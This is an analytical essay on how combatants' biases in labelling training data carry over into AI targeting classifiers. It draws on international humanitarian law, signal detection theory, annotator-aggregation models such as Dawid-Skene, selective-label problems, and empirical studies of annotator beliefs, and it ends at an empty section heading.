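# Whose Judgments Define the Target When Combatants Label Training Data

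## Labels, annotators and the legal categories of people in war

A targeting classifier is a computer program that sorts images, signals or names into possible military targets and everything else. Developers often build one by supervised learning, in which people attach an answer, called a label, to each of many examples, and the program is adjusted until it reproduces those labels and can extend them to new examples. Anyone who assigns labels is an annotator, even if they do so only as a by-product of other duties. In a war, the annotators may be soldiers or intelligence officers of one side, while the examples show the other side's fighters and the civilians who live among them. The program learns to treat as targets what those annotators would call targets, so its results depend on who they are and which question they thought they were answering.

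### From labelled examples to a cut-off

Whitty (2022), in *The Battle with Data*, explains training to fellow military officers as a kind of loop. The program classifies an example, compares its answer with the label, and shifts so as to make the error smaller. In symbols, example i consists of some data xᵢ (say, a drone frame) and a label yᵢ, which is 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile". The program turns every frame into a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and training looks for the settings that minimise

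(1/n) · Σ L(s(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of examples and L is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. Somebody then picks a cut-off t, and the program flags a new frame whenever s(x) is at least t. A lower t means more flagged people. The person in the frame enters the sum only as pixels and as yᵢ. If the label is wrong, training pulls the program towards the wrong answer just as hard as it would have pulled towards the right one.

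Testing doesn't necessarily expose this. Developers normally measure accuracy on labelled examples that they held back from training, so a program with 95% accuracy agrees with its labels 95% of the time. In targeting, the false positive that matters is a civilian or harmless object that a person labels, or a program classifies, as a target. The test can only count disagreements between program and label, so a civilian whom both call hostile counts as correct. Users may not catch such errors either. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) had 225 people judge invented classifiers, three of which were right exactly 73% of the time. People forgave mistakes more readily on items that humans also found hard to classify. The items were sentences about laptops and jackets, so the finding may not apply to drone footage. If it does, users would be more forgiving of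 mistakes on ambiguous frames, where bad labels are probably most common.

Engineers call the labels "ground truth", but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves that term for the true value of whatever annotators are trying to measure, which may be unknown or contested. In practice, teams use "gold" labels, often from experts, or "silver" labels, which merge several people's answers, mostly by majority vote. If three of five annotators see a rifle in a frame and two see a shovel, the merged label is "rifle", just as it would be if all five had seen a rifle. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces majority voting to the assumption that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. Adding annotators may not resolve disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, whose work the paper reviews, found that disagreement about how sentences relate to each other persisted as they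 collected more ratings.

Teams also report inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same label, usually as kappa, a figure that corrects for chance. A high kappa indicates agreement, but it is easily mistaken for accuracy. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects that high scores require removing annotators or labels that diverge. Five members of one platoon might reach a high kappa on footage of the village they patrol while all making the same mistake about what men there carry.

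More sophisticated methods of merging labels have the same limit. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) compares majority voting on images of Indian traffic with STAPLE, a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and the unknown correct label together. The majority labels produced better models. That is reassuring for vehicle types, which most people can recognise in a picture. But STAPLE infers reliability from the pattern of answers, so it can do little to detect a bias that all annotators share, and majority voting cannot detect one at all.

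### Four questions about one frame

A drone camera shows an adult man beside a motorcycle, holding a long object. An annotator could face four questions about him.

An annotator who labels the object a rifle, a shovel or a length of pipe is using a descriptive label, one that states a fact. The picture may be too poor to show which it is, but somebody who walked up to the motorcycle could find out.

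The image will rarely show whether the man is a farmer, a guard, a courier or a fighter. To label his role, the annotator has to rely on something outside the frame, such as where the motorcycle came from or what men on motorcycles in that district usually do. "Fighter" is still a descriptive label, but somebody first had to decide whom the label covers, including whether it applies to a man who stores weapons for his cousin. The annotator's beliefs about the local population then fill in whatever the image lacks.

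A person's legal status in war depends on a body of rules as well as on facts about the person. An army cook holding a ladle is a combatant in a war between states, and a shepherd who carries a rifle to guard against thieves is a civilian. Correctly identifying what a person is holding therefore doesn't settle whether they are a combatant or a civilian.

A label for whether a person may be attacked at a given moment is normative, because it records a verdict under a rule. An annotator can't reach that verdict from the person's status alone, since a soldier who is surrendering may not be attacked, while a civilian who is firing a mortar may be. The verdict can change from one frame to the next. It also depends on factors other than the person, including bystanders and the precautions an attacker owes them.

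Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Judging facts, judging norms*, but use "factual" instead of "descriptive". They found that annotators label objects differently when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked what it is, so a developer cannot safely infer from factual labels whether a rule was broken. In this field, "descriptive" can also refer to the separate view that an item can have several valid labels, as it does in *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026).

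In targeting, people can also mistake a legal judgment for a fact. A labelling menu that offers "enemy combatant" alongside "truck" and "building" mixes a legal judgment with names of objects, and the training file stores all the labels in the same format.

### Combatants, civilians and doubt

The legal categories come mainly from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. Under Article 43, members of a party's armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants and have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. The enemy may attack them whatever they are doing, until they are *hors de combat*, meaning in enemy hands, clearly surrendering, or too badly hurt to defend themselves. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces, except inhabitants who spontaneously take up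 arms against an approaching invader. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

The treaty does not define direct participation. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) after five meetings of legal experts, sets three conditions that an act must meet together. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The purpose of the act must be to support one party to the detriment of another. Preparing for a specific act also counts as participation, as does travelling to and from it. If the man in our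 frame is a civilian, he is therefore open to attack while riding home from an ambush but not while riding home from his field, and the two pictures may be identical.

In many wars, a state fights an armed group whose members seldom wear uniforms or carry identity cards. Melzer defines membership in such a group's fighting forces by function. A person belongs to those forces, and stops being a civilian, only if he has a *continuous combat function*, a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. Someone with that role is a lawful target even between operations. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also participate directly in hostilities, and so do people who only smuggle or make weapons outside specific operations. Melzer rejects abstract affiliation and family ties as tests of membership because they are prone to error and abuse.

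The guidance is the ICRC's own reading and doesn't bind states. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) compares it with the approach of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Israel's High Court of Justice took a different approach in a 2006 judgment that Melzer quotes. The court classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that a man who has made such a group his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts loses his immunity even during the rests between them. During such a rest, a lawyer who follows the court might label him a "civilian", while one who applies the ICRC's rules for wars against such groups might label him a "member of an organised armed group". Both could still agree that he is a lawful target.

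States also disagree about how to treat people whose status is in doubt. Article 50 of the Protocol provides that when there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States never joined the Protocol, and its Defense Department's manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The department reversed that position in 2023. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, a statement by the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

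Nasu and Watts, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), think the new wording goes further than the treaty. The Protocol's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on persons, and some states that did join the Protocol apply the rule sparingly. The United Kingdom confines it to "substantial doubt", while under Norway's manual, the doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking. Van Coller, in another Articles of War post on the *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, collects the wording of more than twenty states and would prefer a plain instruction to treat the doubtful person as a civilian. Some of the critics van Coller cites have a more practical complaint, that the American text doesn't specify how much evidence would overcome the presumption. An annotator who follows the manual therefore still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

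Binary labels are also poorly suited to a rule about doubt. An annotator who can't tell what the man is holding, and who follows Article 50, enters "civilian". A reader of the file would take that label for a finding, when it records a default. If the project discards every frame that annotators mark "unsure", the program will never train on a case in which the rule made a difference.

### How combatants come to supply labels

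Papenmeier and colleagues distinguish labels that people add to data afterwards from labels that come with the data, like the star rating on a review. Armed forces can produce both kinds of label.

To label a man deliberately, an analyst draws a box around him in stored footage and picks a category from a menu. This at least makes the choice of category explicit, and the project can record who made it and under what instructions.

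A drone crew might write "one enemy fighter killed" in an operational record for a purpose unrelated to machine learning, perhaps to report a result to a superior. Years later, a developer could pair the entry with the footage and obtain a labelled example with almost no effort. This is tempting because, according to Whitty, labelled data for military systems is often scarce, while civilian developers have plenty of labelled images of things like birds and stop signs. But the crew's phrase conflates the man's role, his status and the lawfulness of the strike.

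Intelligence staff also compile lists of known enemy members. A program can learn what the listed people have in common, such as their patterns of communication, and search the wider population for others like them. *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by Andersin in Articles of War, describes one such system from press reports. It gave each person a score from one to a hundred for the probability of affiliation with an armed group. According to the same reports, the definition of an "operative" widened until the system identified police and civil defence workers as members. A list of this kind indicates a person's role, though not always accurately. Melzer's recruiters and financiers could easily be on it, and anyone who treats a high score as permission to attack has not considered the person's legal status or what the person is doing now.

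Annotators who supply labels in any of these ways are combatants if they belong to a party's armed forces. Article 43 bases combatant status on membership, so it covers military intelligence officers and imagery analysts at desks far from the front as well as infantrymen. Officers of a civilian intelligence agency may not be covered, although their loyalties and their superiors' expectations probably resemble those of their military colleagues. That similarity may matter more to the quality of a label than the legal difference does.

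Melzer generally treats a party's private contractors and civilian employees as civilians, though the prevailing view at the expert meetings was that a state which authorises contractors to fight on its behalf makes them members of its armed forces, whether or not they enlist. Marking archived frames in an office is quite different from fighting. It looks more like making weapons, which Melzer treats as civilian work when it happens outside a specific operation, than like passing coordinates to a gun crew. Marking a live feed during a strike would be harder to classify. The contractor's staff may also live in a country with no part in the war and care little who wins. Even so, if the military customer writes the category definitions and decides which answers count as correct, their labels will reflect a combatant's idea of a target.

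## Theory: how an annotator's threshold becomes the model's threshold

Two annotators who are equally good at telling fighters from civilians can still produce very different labels if one requires more evidence than the other before answering "hostile". Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, distinguishes an annotator's sensitivity, which is how well they tell the two groups apart, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they require. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, then turns to airport baggage screeners and doctors reading mammograms. An annotator looking at a blurred man with a long object has much the same problem.

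### Same eyesight, different criterion

Suppose an annotator combines everything they notice about a person into one number, x, the strength of the evidence that the person is a fighter. Values of x are mostly low for civilians and high for fighters, but the groups overlap because some farmers carry long tools and some fighters carry nothing. In the simplest version of the theory, x follows a bell curve of equal width in each group. Let civilians follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let fighters follow N(2,1). Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so here d′ = 2.

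Suppose the camera shows 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters. An annotator with criterion c marks everyone whose evidence exceeds c. The annotator therefore marks a share 1 − Φ(c) of the civilians and 1 − Φ(c − 2) of the fighters, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.

| Criterion | Civilians marked (of 950) | Fighters marked (of 50) | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
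| 1.5 | 63 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 293 | 47 | 3 |

The lenient annotator finds 12 more fighters than the strict one and marks 230 more civilians. Sensitivity is the same in both rows. Because there are 19 civilians for every fighter, civilians make up nearly two-thirds of the people even the strict annotator marks. They make up 86% of those the lenient one marks.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that, at a given sensitivity, nobody can reduce misses without adding false alarms. A better camera could avoid this trade-off by raising sensitivity. If it raised d′ to 3, the strict annotator would catch 47 fighters without marking any more civilians.

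### The best criterion for a given set of costs

Neither 1.5 nor 0.5 is correct in itself. Let p be the share of fighters, C_FP the cost of marking a civilian and C_M the cost of missing a fighter, with correct answers costing nothing. An annotator who wants to keep the expected cost low should answer "hostile" whenever

P(fighter | x) · C_M > P(civilian | x) · C_FP

Bayes' rule says that the odds of this person being a fighter equal the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a likelihood ratio: the height of the fighters' curve at x divided by the height of the civilians' curve. Substituting and rearranging, the annotator should answer "hostile" when the likelihood ratio exceeds

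β = ((1 − p)/p) × (C_FP/C_M)

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best criterion:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second raises the criterion when fighters are rare or when marking a civilian as a fighter carries a high penalty, and lowers it when missing a fighter does. Landy derives the same formula from a table of gains for each combination of truth and answer.

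With p = 0.05, the first factor in β is 19. An annotator who judges the two errors equally bad therefore has β = 19 and x* of about 2.47, and marks 16 fighters and 6 civilians. One who judges a miss ten times worse than a false alarm has β = 1.9 and x* of about 1.32, and marks 38 fighters and 89 civilians. The two annotators may agree about what is in every picture and about how many fighters live in the district. The chance that a person exactly at the criterion is a fighter is 50% for the first annotator and 9% for the second.

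The formula can also be used to work out which weighting of errors a given criterion suits. A criterion of 1.5 is best for someone who thinks a miss is about seven times as bad as a false positive, and 0.5 is best for someone who thinks it is about 52 times as bad. Few annotators would put a number on this if asked. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the acceptable trade-off as "an inherently subjective value judgment" in a report on airport security, and finds that security officials make assumptions about it without stating them. A labelling guide whose only instruction is "mark all fighters" leaves the same judgment to the annotator.

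### Fear, reward and the value of an outsider's life

The criterion depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so multiplying that ratio by k moves the criterion by ln(k)/d′. In the example, a tenfold change moves it by 1.15 and a twofold change by 0.35. Landy shows that the effects of costs and of expected numbers are additive, so several modest pressures in one direction can add up to a large one.

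An annotator who values a civilian on the other side at a tenth of one on their own side multiplies C_FP by 0.1. If the costs were equal to begin with, this alone lowers the criterion from 2.47 to 1.32. The shift can happen without the annotator hating anyone or believing anything false about what is in the picture.

Fear can shift the criterion in two ways. Annotators who imagine a missed fighter killing somebody in their own unit have raised C_M, and they may also have raised p if fear has persuaded them that the valley is full of fighters. An annotator who weighs both errors equally but believes that 73% of these people are fighters will put the criterion at 0.5, and so will one who knows the true figure but thinks a miss is 52 times worse than a false alarm. Their labels would be indistinguishable. Landy states explicitly that an experimenter can recover only d′ and the criterion from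 a judge's answers, not the reasons for the criterion. Anyone trying to fix the labels therefore can't tell from them whether better intelligence would help, since it might correct the first annotator but would do nothing for the second.

Prejudice is another explanation. According to *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a shift in the evidence can have the same effect as an opposite shift in the criterion. If every villager looks one unit more dangerous to an annotator than to a neutral observer, the labels are the same as if the annotator had required one unit less evidence.

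Suppose both errors carry a loss of one unit and a commander gives half a unit of praise for every "hostile" mark, right or wrong. Marking a civilian now carries a net loss of 0.5, while missing a fighter carries a loss of 1.5 because the annotator also forgoes the praise. The ratio of these losses falls to a third, and the criterion falls from 2.47 to 1.92. Once the praise reaches a full unit, the annotator loses nothing by marking a civilian, and the best policy is to mark everybody. Praising only correct "hostile" marks would also lower the criterion, but never so far that marking everybody becomes the best policy, and somebody would have to find out who the fighters were.

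Landy's baggage screeners face similar opposing pressures, because bombs are very rare but missing one is a catastrophe. But a screener's false alarm leads to a search and an annoyed passenger. The comparison therefore understates the harm of a false positive in targeting, which may end in a death that the annotator never hears about.

Lynn and Barrett (2014) apply the same reasoning to faces. When missing a threat is the worse error, even a mild scowl should pass for anger, and when a false accusation would be embarrassing, the threshold should rise. The theory seems fairly reliable about the direction in which people move their threshold, but not about how far they move it. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people faced with unequal rewards moved their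 criterion less than the formula recommends, while animals sometimes moved it too far. Landy adds that people seem poorly equipped to choose a good criterion when one category is much rarer than the other, as fighters are here. Koß and colleagues consider it an open question how people settle on a criterion at all, and Lynn and colleagues note that people lean one way or the other even in experiments that give them no reason to.

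Fear may not shift an annotator's criterion the way a more serious miss would. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that people expecting a possible electric shock became slightly better at a perceptual task, with average d′ rising from 1.55 to 1.66, but showed no significant change in criterion. This is consistent with the theory, in which fear lowers the best criterion only if it makes a miss seem worse or leads the annotator to expect more fighters, and dread of a shock need not do either.

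### What the program copies

Suppose that the annotators answered "hostile" whenever x exceeded c, and that the program has access to the same evidence. The score s(x) that best fits their labels is 0 below c and 1 above it. Any cut-off t between 0 and 1 then flags exactly the people whose x exceeds c, so a developer cannot make the program more cautious by raising t within that range.

Real annotators are inconsistent, and the program works from pixels rather than from x, so in practice the score rises gradually. It passes 0.5 roughly at the annotators' criterion, where they answer "hostile" half the time. Here a higher t does flag fewer people, and could in principle undo a lenient criterion. But the developer can't learn from the labels how far to raise t, because the cut-off that best matches the labels is the one that reproduces the annotators' own threshold.

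With a mixed team, the cut-off determines which annotator's threshold the model follows. If a strict annotator with a criterion of 1.5 labels half the frames and a lenient one with a criterion of 0.5 labels the rest, people who fall between the two criteria get the label "hostile" half the time and a score near 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 then reproduces the lenient annotator's decisions about these people, and a cut-off of 0.6 reproduces the strict annotator's. The developer may not realize that the cut-off has this effect.

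A program that copied the lenient annotator perfectly would get 100% accuracy on held-out labels, even though 86% of the people it flagged would be civilians. Although the program has no comrades or commander, it would still flag people as though missing a fighter were 52 times as bad as flagging a civilian. The training file would not record that anyone had chosen that figure.

### Why more annotators may not help

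An obvious remedy is to have several people label each frame and then work out whom to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do this for patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe one of Dawid and Skene's examples, in which five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a long-standing workhorse of crowdsourcing.

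Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with the chance of each answer for each true status. With two labels, two numbers determine the table: a, the chance that the annotator calls a fighter hostile, and b, the chance that the annotator calls a civilian hostile. Because the true labels are hidden, Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between two steps. It uses estimates of the annotators' error rates to work out the probable true labels, then uses those labels to re-estimate the error rates.

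1. For each frame, take the share of annotators who answered "hostile" as a first guess at the probability μ that the person is a fighter.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and calculate a and b for each annotator, along with π, the overall share of fighters.
3. Use those rates to recalculate each frame's probability, μ = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B). A is the chance that annotators would give exactly these answers about a fighter, found by multiplying their individual chances together. B is the same for a civilian.
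4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the numbers settle.

This can improve on voting. Suppose three annotators each have a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, in a population that is 5% fighters. If all three answer "hostile", μ is 97%. If only two do, μ is 32%, so "not hostile" is more likely despite the majority vote. The method needs at least three annotators, as Walter and Irwig explain. With three, there are seven unknowns (two error rates per annotator, plus π), and the eight possible patterns of answers supply exactly seven independent counts.

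The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true status. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that this requires errors to come from slips and inattention, not from a bias connected with the content. Walter and Irwig doubted the assumption even for doctors, because clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients in the same way. It seems even less likely to hold for soldiers from one unit, who had the same briefing and lost the same friends.

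Suppose three annotators from one platoon have all come to treat any man on a motorcycle as hostile. They label 100 frames.

| Frames | True status | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 men riding to an ambush | Fighter | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Fighter |
| 15 men riding to market | Civilian | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Fighter |
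| 80 people on foot | Civilian | Not hostile | Not hostile | Not hostile | Civilian |

The annotators agree perfectly, so kappa is 1. Step 1 produces only zeros and ones, step 2 assigns no errors to anyone, and step 3 changes nothing. The procedure stops and estimates that all three annotators have a false-positive rate of zero and that 20% of the people are fighters. The true false-positive rate is 16%, and only 5% of the people are fighters.

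Adding a fourth annotator who knows about market day and labels all 100 frames correctly doesn't correct the result. For the newcomer to be right, the other three must have made the same mistake 15 times. If their errors were independent, at a rate of 16% each, all three would mislabel the same civilian in fewer than one of the 95 cases. The procedure therefore accepts the platoon's labels and estimates that the newcomer misses three-quarters of all fighters. A manager who relied on these estimates to decide whom to dismiss would dismiss the only accurate annotator.

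Walter and Irwig came across a milder version in real data. Three radiologists had read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. The estimated false-positive rates were 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%, and the second reader also appeared to miss the most cases. That reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that correlated errors by the other two would also fit the figures. With four or more readers, an analyst can test whether independence fits the data, though the test may have little power. The platoon has only three annotators, and they agree completely, so an analyst cannot test independence there.

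Repeated checking has the same weakness. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what happens when people or AI systems repeatedly inspect a label and answer "pass" or "fail". If the analyst assumes the reviews are independent, but a shared bias towards a wrong label outweighs the reviewers' ability to see the error, the analyst's confidence in that label converges to 100%. An analyst who allows for the bias avoids false certainty but may never learn the answer. Yang and colleagues prove this for the case in which a biased reviewer passes a wrong label exactly as often as an unbiased one passes a right label. In that case, an analyst who starts out 60% sure of the label and puts the chance of a shared bias at 30% ends up 78% sure after endless inspections. A fresh label from a source that the bias affects differently can help. For the platoon, that would mean asking somebody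 from outside it or visiting the market.

An even more basic gap is that swapping the two true labels, and each annotator's a and b to match, leaves the fit unchanged, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. The analyst must therefore assume from the start that, say, one particular annotator applies the label "hostile" to fighters more often than to civilians. Models such as the one in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) estimate the biases of whole groups of annotators, but they need more than one group to compare.

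### When the label depends on the strike

In operational records, what is known about a person can depend on what someone did to them. Statisticians speak of selective labels when outcomes are known only for cases on which someone chose to act. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant repays only by granting the loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing. If Y is the true outcome, X the recorded information and D = 1 a decision to act, then a program trained on the known outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. The developer probably wanted P(Y | X), because the program was trained only on people who already looked suspicious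 to someone but will be used on everyone.

A bank learns whether the loans it made were repaid, but the outcome of a strike is harder to check. Someone would have to reach the site, identify the dead and ask the neighbours about them, often on ground the attacker doesn't hold. If nobody does, a drone crew's "enemy fighter killed" enters the training data as if it were confirmed, although it records only what the crew believed when they fired.

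No one can observe what the rider would have done next, either. He might have gone on to his field, which would have been fairly good evidence that he was a farmer. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses this as a separate problem, "intervention effects", in which the decision itself determines which outcome can occur. Labels that annotators assign to stored footage avoid this problem because they don't depend on a later decision to act, but they still reflect the annotators' criterion.

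Missed fighters are also more likely to be discovered than civilians mislabeled as fighters. A missed fighter may attack a patrol the following week, and somebody will then go back to the footage and correct the label. When a civilian is killed as a fighter, no later attack prompts a correction. With the strict criterion of 1.5, a review that relied on later attacks could eventually find all 15 missed fighters and none of the 63 civilians, and the sensible response to that review would be to lower the criterion.

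Occasional investigations do little to correct the file. Suppose an army acted on all 340 of the lenient annotator's marks, then thoroughly investigated a random tenth of them and corrected the file. It would find about 29 civilians. Of the 311 people still listed as fighters, 85% would be civilians, compared with 86% before. The investigated sample would be much more useful for estimating the error rate than for correcting the file, if somebody used it that way.

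Uncorrected labels can also change the next round of judgments. Suppose a new annotator sees that 340 of the 1,000 people in the archive are labeled as fighters and takes p to be 0.34. If this annotator also thinks a miss is 52 times as bad as a false positive, the formula gives a criterion of −0.64, which is below the average civilian. The annotator then marks about 702 civilians along with all 50 fighters, and the next annotator will take p to be 0.75. Nobody applies the formula this literally, but a program can take the annotator's role in this cycle if its flags lead to strikes and the strike records become training data.

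The loop can also run towards fewer targets. Annotators who weigh the errors equally mark only 22 people in the first round. Successors who took p to be 0.022 would raise the criterion to 2.89 and mark 11. In this simple version, the loop amplifies the first labels' bias in either direction, and the pressures on combatants described above mostly push towards marking more people.

Statisticians have partial remedies, but most need data that a war doesn't readily provide. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers' rules. For example, a lenient loan officer's approvals show what happens to applicants whom a strict one would reject. The paper calls the assumptions needed to pin down the error rate in full "overly strong", and its method also needs true outcomes for the cases on which someone acted. If the decision-maker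 saw or heard things that nobody recorded, such as an intercepted call that the crew heard but the archive lacks, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible answers (partial identification).

The 2018 paper on expert consistency suggests relying on human judgments where experts consistently agree and on observed outcomes elsewhere. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that combining labels this way worked best in simulations with various kinds of shared bias, apart from one acknowledged failure mode. This approach would be risky with the platoon, because its members agree most consistently about the men riding to market. Lists of known militants raise a related difficulty. Developers may respond with positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on some known members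 of a class and a large group whose status is unknown.

### If there is no single true status

This arithmetic assumes that each person in the frame really is either a fighter or a civilian, and that annotators just can't see clearly which. That kind of assumption is reasonable for the object in the man's hands, but less so for "fighter". On the ICRC's reading, a man who only raises money for an armed group is a civilian, but an army with a wider definition might count him as a member, and a better camera wouldn't settle which is right.

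The strict annotator marked 98 people, 35 of them fighters. If 20 of the other 63 raise money for the group, 36% of the marks are correct under the narrow definition and 56% under the wide one. The annotator's measured sensitivity and criterion would also change with the definition, even though the labels stayed the same. So an auditor who wants to estimate a criterion must first decide whose definition to use, even when working from frames whose answers are supposedly known. Judgments about whether someone may be attacked are even harder to fit into two fixed curves, because the same man can move from one curve to the other within an afternoon.

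Dawid and Skene's model makes the same assumption, that each item has one hidden true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested what happens when that assumption fails. It simulated 150 annotators, split 80% to 20% into two groups whose true opinions differed on some of 500 items. As the share of disputed items grew, Dawid and Skene's model and the other standard methods still recovered the majority's answers but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. The paper's own model estimates a separate true label for each group, and it recovered most of both groups' answers. In a targeting project, that would preserve a disagreement between, say, military lawyers and drone crews over the man who raises money. Someone would then have to choose which group's answer the program learns.

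## Experiments on annotators' identity, instructions and pay

If the theory is right, labels should change with what annotators believe, which question they answer and what they stand to gain. Researchers have tested this by giving the same items to different people, or to similar people under different instructions. Most of the annotators were online crowd workers and many of the items were offensive posts, so the results don't apply directly to soldiers labeling drone footage.

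### Beliefs predict labels better than demographics do

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were written in African American English, and five merely contained swearwords. The annotators also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

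Annotators who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings. More conservative annotators also gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.44). The annotators' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average and white annotators 3.59, and their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

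The same scale also predicted harsher ratings of posts in African American English, but the correlation was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary commercial labelling because only six people rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, and conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

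An army would worry about the same combination, in which annotators excuse hostility towards a group and see hostility in what the group does. But there is no independent measure of how offensive a post is, so the ratings show that labels vary with annotators' beliefs, not which annotators are wrong or whether they differ in sensitivity or in criterion. The question of what the motorcyclist is holding has a right answer, and beliefs may have less influence when the picture is clear.

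Sap and colleagues also tested whether these beliefs were reflected in the scores of Perspective API, a widely used program that rates text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average on the racist-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot study.

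Projects usually collect too few labels per item to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, where three to five raters per conversation is typical. They recruited across age and ethnic groups and kept 104 of the raters after quality checks. The group that agreed most internally depended on the measure used. Latino raters ranked first on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, while white raters ranked first on the share who chose the most popular answer. An army that reported high agreement within one of its units would have to say which measure it had used, and the figure would still describe only that unit.

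Majority voting works especially badly when a label concerns a group with few members among the annotators. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) study posts that may demean a demographic group. If only one of five annotators belongs to that group, and she finds a post offensive but the other four don't, majority voting labels it "not offensive". Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue that members of the targeted group are usually better placed to judge, because they suffer the harm and tend to know more about it.

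The program in that paper predicts which group a post targets and then how members of that group would rate it. A version given only the text missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding either demographic details or answers to a short survey about people's experience of online content reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Predictions of the targeted group's average rating improved by 22%.

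The program could make those predictions only because some annotators belonged to the targeted groups. When an army labels footage of a village, probably nobody from the village takes part, and no statistical method can infer the villagers' answers from the soldiers' labels. Recruiting villagers would add knowledge about what local farmers carry and when the market opens. It might also add a new bias, since some villagers will have cousins in the armed group.

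Demographic details often predict an individual's labels poorly. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), who found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each modelled in isolation, did not effectively predict disagreement on a hate-speech task. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant gender differences across several tasks. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 works and warned against assuming that members of a group label alike. They cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. They also cite a 2025 study in which individual annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, which limits how well anything can predict a single label.

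These findings are consistent with Sap and colleagues' first study, which found a weak effect of race and a strong effect of beliefs. They suggest that an auditor would learn more by asking military annotators what share of the valley's men they think are fighters than by recording their age or education. However, people on one side of a war, unlike people in the same age group, share briefings, losses and an enemy, and none of these experiments had two warring sides label the same items.

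### Asking for facts or for a verdict

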